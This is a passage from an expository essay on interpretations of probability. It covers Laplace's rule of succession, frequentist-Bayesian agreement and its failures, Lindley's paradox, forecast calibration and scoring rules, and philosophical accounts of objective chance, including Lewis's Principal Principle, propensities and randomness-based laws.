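2. Each later ball is a toss, and counts as heads if it lands to the left of the first ball. With the first ball at 0.7, this happens with probability 0.7.
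3. After three heads, the four balls divide the line into five gaps. We know the order of the balls but not their positions, so the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. Four of the five gaps are to the left of the first ball.

After r heads in n tosses, r + 1 of the n + 2 gaps are to the left of the first ball, so the credence in heads is (r + 1)/(n + 2). This formula, Laplace's *rule of succession*, gives the frequency we would have seen with one extra head and one extra tail.

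Other priors add different amounts. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1, and adds half a head and half a tail. After three heads, it gives 3.5/4, or 7/8. Someone with a uniform prior who had seen 49 heads and 49 tails before those three heads would have a credence of 53/103, or about 0.51.

The rule also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If an unfamiliar die shows three sixes in three throws, a uniform prior over the probability of a six gives a 4/5 chance that the next throw is a six. A uniform prior over all the ways of dividing the probability among six faces gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 6), or 4/9. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident.

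### No failures in 100 trials

Suppose a component has worked in all 100 trials. The observed failure rate is 0, while the rule of succession gives a failure probability of 1/102, or about 0.0098. An insurer who promised to pay £1 million if the component failed the next trial would charge nothing on the first estimate and about £9,800 on the second.

The upper limits are much closer together. A frequentist can set the limit at the failure rate p for which 100 trials without a failure would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 0.0295. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the failure rate is above p is (1 − p)¹⁰¹, so the corresponding Bayesian limit is about 0.0292. Here the prior has the same effect as one more trial without a failure.

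Frequentists can also use Laplace's formula instead of the raw frequency, judging it as a procedure by how well it performs over many repetitions. For three tosses of a fair coin, its average squared error is 0.03, against 0.083 for the raw frequency. It does better whenever the probability of heads is between about 0.12 and 0.88, and worse for more lopsided coins. To choose between the two, a frequentist has to decide which probabilities of heads matter most, which is much like choosing a prior.

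### When more data brings agreement

Suppose the bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. The usual 95% confidence interval for its bias runs from 0.570 to 0.630, and the 95% credible interval from a uniform prior runs from 0.569 to 0.630. The person who had already seen 49 heads and 49 tails would get an interval from about 0.562 to 0.620. After 100,000 tosses with 60,000 heads, even this person's estimate would be 0.5999.

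The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, which Freedman (1999) describes in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, explains this agreement. With a large sample, the Bayesian estimate is close to the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable (for a coin, the relative frequency). The posterior also has nearly the same bell shape and spread as the errors a frequentist would expect from the maximum likelihood estimate. A 95% credible interval therefore has coverage of about 95%, and each school can use the other's intervals.

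The theorem requires independent and identically distributed observations from a correct model. The model must be smooth, meaning that a small change in an unknown quantity makes only a small change in the probabilities, and the number of unknown quantities must be finite and fixed. The prior must spread some credence smoothly around the true value, which can't be at the edge of the possible range. If the component in the last example can never fail, its failure rate is 0, which is at the edge, so the posterior will concentrate near 0 but never look like a bell curve.

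A prior that excludes the truth is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, a drawer holds one coin with a 0.3 probability of heads and one with 0.7. If someone has secretly replaced both with a coin whose probability is 0.6, a person who is certain of the original two will become increasingly confident that they have the 0.7 coin. Their credence in heads on the next toss will approach 0.7, while the frequency of heads tends to 0.6.

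### When there are too many unknowns

More data may not help if it also brings more unknowns. Suppose we toss 10,000 bent coins three times each, and each has a 0.9 probability of heads. About 27,000 of the 30,000 tosses land heads. A subjectivist with a separate uniform prior for each coin applies the rule of succession to each, and the estimates average about 0.74. The 95% credible interval for the coins' average bias runs from roughly 0.737 to 0.743. Adding more coins narrows the interval, but it stays near 0.74. Only more tosses per coin would move it towards 0.9, which fits Freedman's warning that the sample has to be large relative to the number of unknown quantities.

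Each prior looks modest on its own, but anyone who holds all 10,000 of them is over 99.9% certain in advance that the average bias lies between 0.49 and 0.51. A sensible subjectivist would instead treat the coins as exchangeable, so that heads on some coins raise the credence in heads on the rest. This solves the problem here, but it means the details of the prior matter even with 30,000 tosses.

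With infinitely many unknowns, agreement can fail even when the Bayesian's estimates are good. Freedman considers an infinite list of unknown numbers, measured more and more accurately. The two schools come to agree about any fixed, finite part of the list. The Bayesian's estimates of the whole list also converge to the truth, but a Bayesian who uses the posterior to calculate their total error gets its size wrong. For almost every list drawn from the Bayesian's own prior, the two schools' calculations of that error will at times differ by more than any given number of standard deviations, however large the sample.

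Bayesian estimates can also fail to converge to the truth. Joseph Doob proved that, under broad conditions, they converge for all parameter values except a set to which the prior gives probability 0. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, finds this completely satisfactory if nature picks the value by a random mechanism with known probabilities. If the value is fixed and unknown, and the prior is only a convenience, we need to know which values are the exceptions.

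In the 1960s, Freedman constructed misleading priors. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, summarise the Bayesian reaction as "nobody would ever use a prior like that". So they looked at priors that practising Bayesians had recommended.

In one of their examples, someone measures a length many times without knowing how the errors are distributed, and uses a normal prior for the length and a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, for the errors. For certain symmetrical error distributions with three peaks, the estimated length ends up either too high or too low by a fixed amount, each about half the time. The ordinary average of the measurements would converge to the true length.

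A small change in a prior can determine whether the resulting estimates converge to the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied predictions based on an unlimited list of yes-or-no traits. Their prior mixes the hypotheses that only the first trait matters, only the first two, and so on. The estimates always converge if the prior within each hypothesis is a standard normal distribution, but usually don't if it is flat.

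### Lindley's paradox

A city records 49,581 boys in 98,451 births, a proportion of about 0.5036. If boys and girls were equally probable, the expected number of boys would be 49,225.5, with a standard deviation of about 157. The actual number is 2.27 standard deviations higher, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0235. At the usual 5% significance level, a frequentist rejects the hypothesis that the probability of a boy is exactly one half.

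Suppose a Bayesian gives a credence of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the proportion of boys is exactly one half, and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over all proportions from 0 to 1. If the proportion is exactly one half, the probability of 49,581 boys is about 1 in 5,100. Under the alternative, every number of boys from 0 to 98,451 is equally probable, so 49,581 has a probability of 1 in 98,452. The observed number is about 19 times as probable if the proportion is exactly one half, so the posterior probability of that hypothesis is about 95%.

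This is *Lindley's paradox*. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) points out that the two results do not conflict mathematically, because the p-value is a probability of data given an even ratio, while the posterior is a probability of hypotheses given these births and this prior. The hypothesis of exactly one half predicts the births rather badly, but the uniform alternative predicts them worse because it puts most of its weight on proportions such as 0.2 or 0.8.

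The 95% therefore depends heavily on the alternative:

| Prior | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/2 on exactly 0.5, the rest uniform from 0 to 1 | 95% for exactly 0.5 |
| 1/2 on exactly 0.5, the rest uniform from 0.49 to 0.51 | 28% for exactly 0.5 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1, with no special weight on 0.5 | 98.8% for more than 0.5 |

The last row matches the frequentist result. Half of the two-sided p-value is about 0.012, and so is the posterior probability that the proportion is below 0.5.

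Robert concludes from this that a prior meant to express complete ignorance about the alternative is useless for this kind of test. As that prior spreads over a wider range, the posterior probability of the exact value approaches 1 whatever the data are.

More births would end the disagreement in this city if the proportion stayed at 0.5036. With ten times as many, the p-value would be less than one in a trillion, and the first Bayesian in the table would have odds of about 180 million to 1 against "exactly one half". The paradox persists in larger samples only if the count stays about two standard deviations from the expected number. Robert notes that when the hypothesis is false, that distance instead grows without limit. When the hypothesis is true, a frequentist with a fixed 5% limit rejects it 5% of the time, however large the sample, while the Bayesian becomes less likely to make that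 mistake as the sample grows. A frequentist can also make the mistake less often by lowering the limit for larger samples.

The hypothesis of "exactly one half" may not deserve so much prior credence. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) attributes the paradox to the use of one exact value in place of a range of acceptable ones. That fits the births, since nothing in biology requires a perfectly even ratio. If we ask instead whether the proportion is between 0.49 and 0.51, both schools confidently say yes. But exact values are sometimes plausible. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) argues that in particle physics a single value is often a good approximation to a prior concentrated very close to it. The same might be true of extrasensory perception, where Robert cites a test with a p-value of 0.003 whose data favoured "no effect" by a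 factor of 12.

### Forecasts of one-off events

Before an election, a strict frequentist can say only how often candidates with a similar lead in the polls have won. A subjectivist can give the government a 0.7 probability of winning. If the government loses, the forecast was not necessarily bad, since a credence of 0.7 allows for a loss. Sosa and colleagues give a horse race as a case where it is more natural to describe one's uncertainty than to imagine running the same race repeatedly.

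We can learn more from many forecasts. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, of the events they give a probability of 0.7, about 70% occur, and likewise for other probabilities. The events can be as different as elections, horse races and rainy days. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are generally well calibrated.

Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who announces the average frequency of rain every day is also well calibrated. A *scoring rule* gives each forecast a penalty that depends on what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three people forecast the same 20 elections, of which the government wins 10:

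| Forecaster | Probability of a government win | Government wins | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.5 in all 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.25 |
| Eli | 0.8 in ten, 0.2 in ten | 8 of ten, 2 of ten | 0.16 |
| Fay | 1 in ten, 0 in ten | 8 of ten, 2 of ten | 0.20 |

In the ten elections to which Eli gave a probability of 0.8, the eight wins each carry a penalty of 0.04 and the two losses each carry 0.64, for an average of 0.16. The other ten elections give the same average. Dana and Eli are both perfectly calibrated, but Eli scores better because he separates likely wins from likely losses. Fay separates them equally well but has an extra penalty of 0.04 for overconfidence.

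Someone with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 for announcing 0.8 and 0.20 for announcing 1, so exaggerating increases the expected penalty. Other scoring rules share this property but can rank the forecasters differently. The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Dana averages 0.69 and Eli 0.50, while Fay's penalty is infinite because she gave a probability of 0 to results that occurred. Anyone who predicted heads with probability 1 after three heads in a row would risk an infinite penalty on the next toss.

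These tests need a lot of forecasts. Suppose that events a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 happen only 60% of the time. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level needs about 170 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this. American presidential elections are held every four years, so collecting that many forecasts at one per election would take nearly 700 years. Forecasting all 50 states on one night helps less than 50 independent forecasts would, because the same polling error can affect many states.

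### Certain of being calibrated

By Dawid's theorem, coherent forecasters who get feedback after every forecast must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. This holds for any infinite set of days, provided each day is picked before its outcome is known, for example by one of von Mises's selection rules. Under the forecaster's own credences, the expected error each day (the outcome minus the forecast) is 0 whatever has happened before, so the errors average out in the long run, like wins and losses in a fair game.

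The feedback is essential. Someone who forecasts 1,000 tosses of the coin from the drawer without seeing any results will announce 0.5 every time, even though they are certain that the frequency of heads will be close to 0.3 or 0.7. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) sets out when a coherent person expects to be calibrated with and without feedback.

Dawid regarded his theorem as bad news for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. After 100 days, the maximum has been above the named temperature 80 times. By the forecaster's own credences, the probability of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. Yet the forecaster had already taken all the earlier results into account each day, so by those same credences there is nothing to correct, even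 though the natural response is to start naming higher temperatures. Dawid concluded that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent, but that we should still be ready to revise our own probabilities when they fail this badly.

In a comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that a fully coherent forecaster would have decided in advance how to respond to every possible event, including new theories of the weather. Such a person would have no reason to change their mind after a bad run, and no finite run can show that the long-run frequencies are wrong. Kadane admitted that nobody could list their credences this way, so his defence is less useful to actual forecasters, who must somehow revise their credences when they notice possibilities they had overlooked.

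Dawid had left open whether some set of credences might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. Suppose that whenever a forecaster announces a probability of up to 0.5, the true probability of rain is 0.5 higher. It will then rain on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that forecasters can avoid this problem by picking their forecasts partly at random. Their method achieves approximate calibration on every possible sequence without any knowledge of the weather, which is another reason not to judge forecasters by calibration alone.

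### Does testing by frequency concede the point?

Frequentists may see these tests as support for their view. If we trust a forecaster because 70% of the events they give a probability of 0.7 happen, the 0.7 seems to be a frequency.

But Dana can give the government a 0.5 chance of winning an election where Eli gives it 0.8, and both can be perfectly calibrated. Each number matches a frequency in a group made up of the events to which that forecaster gave the same number. A frequentist who wanted to use one of these groups as the election's reference class would have to choose between the two. Dawid adds that calibration doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions, and that a rain forecast is usually better understood as an estimate of the event itself than of some true probability.

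*The calibration question* (1984) goes further and dismisses limiting frequencies as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. This is hard to accept for someone who has to decide whose forecast to use. A voter who regards all of Eli's 0.8 forecasts as exchangeable, and learns that only half of them came true, should have a credence of about 0.5 the next time Eli says 0.8. The voter can make this correction coherently, even though Eli can't coherently make it himself.

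So subjectivists can test forecasts by frequencies without defining probability as frequency. These tests are harder to reconcile with de Finetti's view that coherence is the only requirement on credences. Eli's forecasts could be coherent and still come true only half as often as he expected. Anyone who calls them bad for that reason is requiring more than coherence.

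## Is there an objective probability that is not a frequency?

Half the atoms in a piece of radium decay within about 1,600 years, and physicists say that each atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying in that time. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that a particular atom will decay within a year can be coherent, but they seem to be wrong about radium. De Finetti could say only that other people's credences differ, and that more data would probably change this person's mind. A frequentist could say that this person is wrong about radium atoms as a group, but not that they are wrong about this atom. But many philosophers think the atom itself has a *chance* of decaying, an objective probability that it would have even if it were the only radium atom that ever existed.

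### Why chances should guide credences

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule that connects chances with credences, and called it the *Principal Principle*:

Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and K) = x.

Here Cr is a reasonable person's credence, and K is any *admissible* information, meaning information that doesn't directly reveal whether A happens. If someone knows that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5, their credence in heads on the next toss should be 0.5, even if they also know that the last ten tosses landed heads. The principle doesn't apply if they have seen the result in a crystal ball, which is an example of inadmissible information from *The Tension in Humeanism*.

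Bayesians need a rule like this whenever they compare hypotheses about chances. The person with two bent coins in a drawer had a credence of 0.09 in getting two heads, given that the coin was the 0.3 one, only because they let the coin's bias determine their credence.

But the principle doesn't follow from the axioms. Someone can be certain that the chance of heads is 0.5, have a credence of 0.9 in heads, and still be coherent. The shares of a cake's weight also satisfy the axioms, and nobody thinks that credences ought to match them. So anyone who says what chances are also has to explain why chances should guide credences when shares of a cake should not.

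### Propensities

Karl Popper proposed in 1957 that a chance is a *propensity*, a physical tendency of an experimental set-up. C. S. Peirce had already compared the "would-be" of a die to a person's habit, but he attributed the "would-be" to the die alone, whereas Popper attributed the propensity to the whole arrangement for throwing the die.

Propensity theorists disagree about what the set-up tends to do. In Popper's early version, a fair die has a very strong tendency to show a three in 1/6 of a long series of throws. In Ronald Giere's version, it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to show a three on a single throw. Popper's version is hard to distinguish from von Mises's frequentism. Giere's gives the single throw a probability, but he has to explain why frequencies match the tendencies. Critics also complain that calling whatever produces the results a "propensity" doesn't explain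 what it is.

Paul Humphreys raised a different objection in 1985. *On the relation between quantum theory and probability* (2021) illustrates it with two dice, a fair one and a rigged one that shows a three with probability 1/4. Someone picks one of them at random, throws it and gets a three. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they threw the rigged die is 3/5. The rigged die has a tendency to produce threes, but a three already thrown has no tendency to have come from the rigged die, because effects don't produce their causes. Propensities therefore seem to violate the axioms that lead to Bayes' theorem.

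*Potentiality realism* (2023) accepts this conclusion and drops the axioms behind Bayes' theorem, much as non-Euclidean geometry drops one of Euclid's postulates. A milder reply uses Rényi's axioms, which treat conditional probability as basic and can leave the backward probability undefined. Lyon objected in 2014 that even these axioms sometimes require a probability for events that have no propensity relation to each other. *A note on probability and Hilbert's VI problem* (2015) offers another system that avoids this problem.

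Changing the axioms makes it harder to keep the Principal Principle. Lewis argued that chances must obey the ordinary axioms because reasonable credences obey them and match known chances. It seems simpler to say that not every probability is a propensity. The dice have propensities of 1/6 and 1/4, and 3/5 is a credence calculated from them. Over many repetitions it is also a frequency, like the 2/3 for the box with the two-headed coin. This reply lets physicists keep the radium atom's propensity, but it means that only some of the probabilities in Bayes' theorem are propensities. It also doesn't explain why a tendency of strength 1/6 should give anyone a credence of 1/6.

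### The best summary of everything that happens

On Lewis's *best-system account*, set out in 1994, the laws of nature belong to the theory that best summarises everything that ever happens. A good summary is simple but also strong, meaning informative. If it includes probabilities, it should also fit the facts, meaning that it should make the actual history as probable as possible. For Lewis, chances are the probabilities that the best theory assigns, not an extra ingredient of the world.

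Suppose a world consists of 10,000 coin tosses in no particular order, 5,012 of them heads. A complete list of the results is very strong but not at all simple, while "Each toss has a 1/2 probability of heads" is very simple. Changing 1/2 to 0.5012 makes the actual history only about 3% more probable, which hardly justifies the loss of simplicity. The chance of heads is therefore 1/2, even though the frequency is 0.5012.

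This account answers several objections to finite frequentism. A coin tossed 1,001 times can be fair, and a very rare kind of atom can get its chance of decay from a formula that covers all atoms, even if the formula gives irrational values. But the account still doesn't allow the whole history to be misleading about the chances. If the coin had landed heads 9,000 times by luck, its chance of heads would not have been 1/2.

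The account also depends on how we measure simplicity. Anyone can make a theory look simple by calling it "T", so Lewis required theories to be written in a language whose basic terms stand for natural properties. He also worried that the right balance between simplicity and strength might depend on human psychology. He hoped that nature would be "kind", meaning that one theory would be best by any reasonable standard.

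Lewis called another problem the "big bad bug". Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 tosses have produced 2,500 heads, and the best summary of the whole history gives heads a chance of 1/2. By that chance, the remaining tosses have a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ of all landing heads. But if they did, there would be 7,500 heads, and the best summary would give a different chance. Under the Principal Principle, someone who knows that the chance is 1/2 should give this future a tiny positive credence. Yet they can also work out that it won't happen, so their credence should be 0. *Chance Debugged* (2021) describes the same contradiction for the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

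Lewis replied by changing the principle. If H is the history so far and T is the true theory of chance, the new version is

Cr(A | H and T) = ch(A | T),

where ch stands for the chance at that time. The person now uses the chance of A *given that T is true*, which is 0 for the troublesome future. Suppose the best summary would stay the same for any final frequency between 0.48 and 0.52. The new principle then changes no credence about the remaining tosses by more than 2 in 100 million.

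Philosophers still disagree about whether Lewis's change was the right solution. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that the original principle might not lead to a contradiction, while Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that Lewis's change doesn't solve the problem. The numerical conflict is negligible in a long history, but it is harder to accept that the chance of heads on today's toss depends partly on future tosses.

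### Laws that allow only random histories

Barrett and Chen (2023), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, start from the fact that ordinary probabilistic laws can allow the same outcomes even when they assign different probabilities. A law that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss allows every infinite sequence of results, and so does a law that gives heads a probability of 0.6. Even someone who could see the whole infinite sequence might therefore be unable to tell which law was true.

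They propose a different kind of law, under which the sequence of results is Martin-Löf random relative to the probabilities for a fair coin, meaning that it passes every statistical test an algorithm could carry out. This law allows any finite opening sequence, but the limiting frequency must be 1/2, so no history satisfies both this law and the corresponding law for 0.6. Lewis's bug also disappears in an endless history, because the law rules out any future that would make it false.

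The law specifies the probabilities instead of deriving them from frequencies, so this account is not a form of frequentism and the charge of circularity doesn't apply to it.

The main objection is that we have to choose a definition of randomness. Schnorr's weaker definition gives a law that allows more histories, and we can't tell from any finite record which law holds. Barrett and Chen accept this and reply that the choice has no empirical consequences. Their laws still leave less undecided than ordinary probabilistic laws, because they at least fix the limiting frequency.

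This kind of law also works in a deterministic theory. In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum mechanics, the starting positions of the particles determine every later measurement. Physicists usually assume these positions are "typical", without defining the term exactly. Barrett and colleagues replace this assumption with a law that the positions are Martin-Löf random relative to the quantum probabilities. Someone who knew all the positions could choose measurements so that every particle gave the result "up". The law therefore guarantees the usual statistics only for series of measurements that an algorithm can specify.

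### From a law to a credence

In their 2025 paper, Barrett and Chen derive the Principal Principle for laws of this kind. They assume that a person fully accepts the randomness law for a fair coin and that, given this law, the person's credences are exchangeable, meaning that they don't depend on the order of the results. The derivation has four steps:

1. By de Finetti's representation theorem, the person reasons as if the coin had an unknown bias θ. The weight they put on each range of biases is their credence that the limiting frequency lies in that range.
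2. The law logically implies that the limiting frequency is 1/2. Anyone who fully accepts the law must therefore have a credence of 1 in that frequency.
3. All the weight is then on θ = 1/2, so the credence in any particular string of n tosses is (1/2)ⁿ.
4. The credence in heads on each toss is therefore 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 whatever the person learns about other tosses.

An ordinary probabilistic law implies only that the limiting frequency is 1/2 *with probability 1*. To use it in step 2, we would also need a rule that we should have credence 1 in anything with probability 1. That rule is a case of the Principal Principle, so the argument would be circular. The randomness law avoids this because it excludes every other limiting frequency outright.

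Neither premise implies the principle by itself. A person can have exchangeable credences without believing in chances, as de Finetti did. A person can also accept the law and coherently have a credence of 0.9 in heads on the first toss and 0.5 on every later one, because changing one toss never affects whether an infinite sequence is random.

Together, however, the premises leave very little to derive. Anyone who gives each string of n tosses a credence of (1/2)ⁿ has exchangeable credences. So for a person who accepts the law, having exchangeable credences is equivalent to obeying the Principal Principle. Barrett and Chen defend exchangeability as a precise form of the assumption scientists make when they treat Monday's electrons like Friday's, and argue that it is as reasonable as induction. That is a good reason to adopt it, but it doesn't show that the person with a credence of 0.9 in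 the first toss is irrational.

The derivation also makes little use of randomness. A law that specified only a limiting frequency of 1/2 would give the same credences, so hypothetical frequentists could use the same argument to explain how a fact about a long run bears on a single bet. Barrett and Chen agree that the proof relies mainly on the frequency, but they say that randomness is needed to make the two premises compatible. For example, a law that heads and tails alternate forever also implies a limiting frequency of 1/2, but nobody who accepts it can have exchangeable credences, because it allows heads-tails-heads-tails and forbids heads-heads-tails-tails.

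For a finite history, the law must limit how far the frequency can be from 1/2 and how compressible the record can be. The principle then holds only approximately. If the history contains 2¹⁰⁰ tosses, one reasonable choice of limits keeps the credence in heads on a single toss within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1/2.

### Credences that no algorithm can calculate

Lewis expected a reasonable person who investigated long enough to end up with credences close to the chances, whatever the chances were. Belot shows in *That Does Not Compute* that, on one natural version of the best-system account, nobody whose credences an algorithm can calculate could do this.

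Belot considers simple worlds whose histories are endless sequences of 0s and 1s. He assumes that every history is Martin-Löf random relative to its own chances, and that every sequence an algorithm can generate has chances of some kind. For 010101…, for example, the natural chances make each term certain. The argument then has four steps:

1. To obey the Principal Principle for every possible set of chances, a person must give each set a positive credence. It follows that they must give a positive credence to every sequence that an algorithm can generate.
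2. If one of these sequences is the actual history, the person will eventually predict each new term correctly and with great confidence, because the rival sequences drop out.
3. Suppose an algorithm can calculate the person's credences. Another algorithm can then use them to generate a sequence that defeats the person. It writes 1 whenever the last term was 0 and the person thinks another 0 is more likely than not. Otherwise it writes 0.
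4. The person never learns to predict this sequence. Either the 1s keep surprising them forever, or the 1s stop and they never come to expect the 0s that follow. This contradicts step 2.

Belot (2023) shows in *Unprincipled* that simple forms of frequentism do no better. If every limiting frequency from 0 to 1 is a possible chance, no prior can satisfy the principle, because nobody can give a positive credence to each of uncountably many hypotheses. If the only possible chances are frequencies that an algorithm can calculate, some priors satisfy the principle, but no algorithm can calculate those priors.

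One way to avoid this problem is to allow fewer possible chances, though any cut-off seems arbitrary. Another is to require only that credences about the next term *approach* the chances as data come in. A uniform prior over a coin's bias meets this weaker requirement for every bias that an algorithm can calculate, but no computable prior meets it for every sequence that an algorithm can generate.

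Barrett and Chen's laws have the same problem if someone assigns positive credence to a separate law for every computable bias. A person who considers only a short list of laws, as working scientists presumably do, avoids the problem. Belot's result is therefore more damaging to Lewis's hope of learning the chances in any possible world than to the use of the Principal Principle in a particular experiment.

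### Declining the choice

Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, wrote that subjectivists "need not make war against other conceptions of probability". *Pluralists* use different concepts of probability for different purposes. They might use chance for the decay of a radium atom, a measure of evidence for how strongly geological data support an earthquake prediction, and credence for a person's confidence that it will rain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek bets that philosophers will keep all three concepts and suggests that the full story may be "something of a patchwork".

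Pluralists agree with frequentists that some probabilities are facts about the world and that long records can test them. They also agree with subjectivists that any statement can be given a probability, including one about a single event or a digit of π. But they need rules to connect these kinds of probability. The most important rule is the Principal Principle, which pluralists still have to justify.

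In September 2026, Höltgen proposed that every probability is the output of a prediction method. His account uses this single concept instead of chances and degrees of belief. He calls predictions calibrated for a finite set of events if they sum to the number of those events that occur. This definition is broader than one that compares only events with the same forecast.

Höltgen uses umbrellas to illustrate the value of calibration. Suppose you lose 1 unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet. You expect to do better with an umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. Now take 100 days with a forecast of 0.1 and 100 with a forecast of 0.6. If the forecasts are calibrated for each group, it rains on 10 days in the first and 60 in the second. By carrying the umbrella only in the second group, you lose 10 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 70 units. You would lose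 130 by always carrying it and 210 by never carrying it. These totals depend only on the number of wet and dry days in each group, whether or not the weather is deterministic.

Calibration also gives Höltgen a reason to follow the probability axioms without relying on a Dutch book argument. If a forecaster's predictions of rain are calibrated over a set of days, the "no rain" forecasts for those days are calibrated only if their sum equals the number of days minus the sum of the rain forecasts. The obvious way to ensure this is to make each "no rain" forecast 1 minus the rain forecast for that day.

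Höltgen's account keeps the frequentist's test, since calibration means that a prediction equals the relative frequency among the events that received it. But he doesn't define probability as that frequency, so a prediction can be wrong. He also keeps the subjectivist view that people construct probabilities and that there are no true ones to discover. He describes the result as a kind of Bayesianism without degrees of belief or betting.

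Nobody knows in advance whether predictions will be calibrated, but Höltgen argues by counting that past success is some evidence of future success, provided that past cases are like a fair sample. If a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases, the average error would look smaller than 0.05 in at most about 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases. Treating past cases as a fair sample is an inductive assumption, much like exchangeability. Höltgen also admits that calibration is too much to hope for when someone faces only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, and suggests more caution in such cases.

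Höltgen's account has the most trouble with the radium atom. Thorp and Shannon's device could beat the odds at a roulette table, but physicists know of no measurement that would predict an atom's decay better than the half-life does. If none is possible, the half-life gives the best possible prediction, and that seems to be a fact about radium. Höltgen concedes that if there were an objectively best predictor, and we were willing to call it true, the differences between his view and Lewis's would become less clear.
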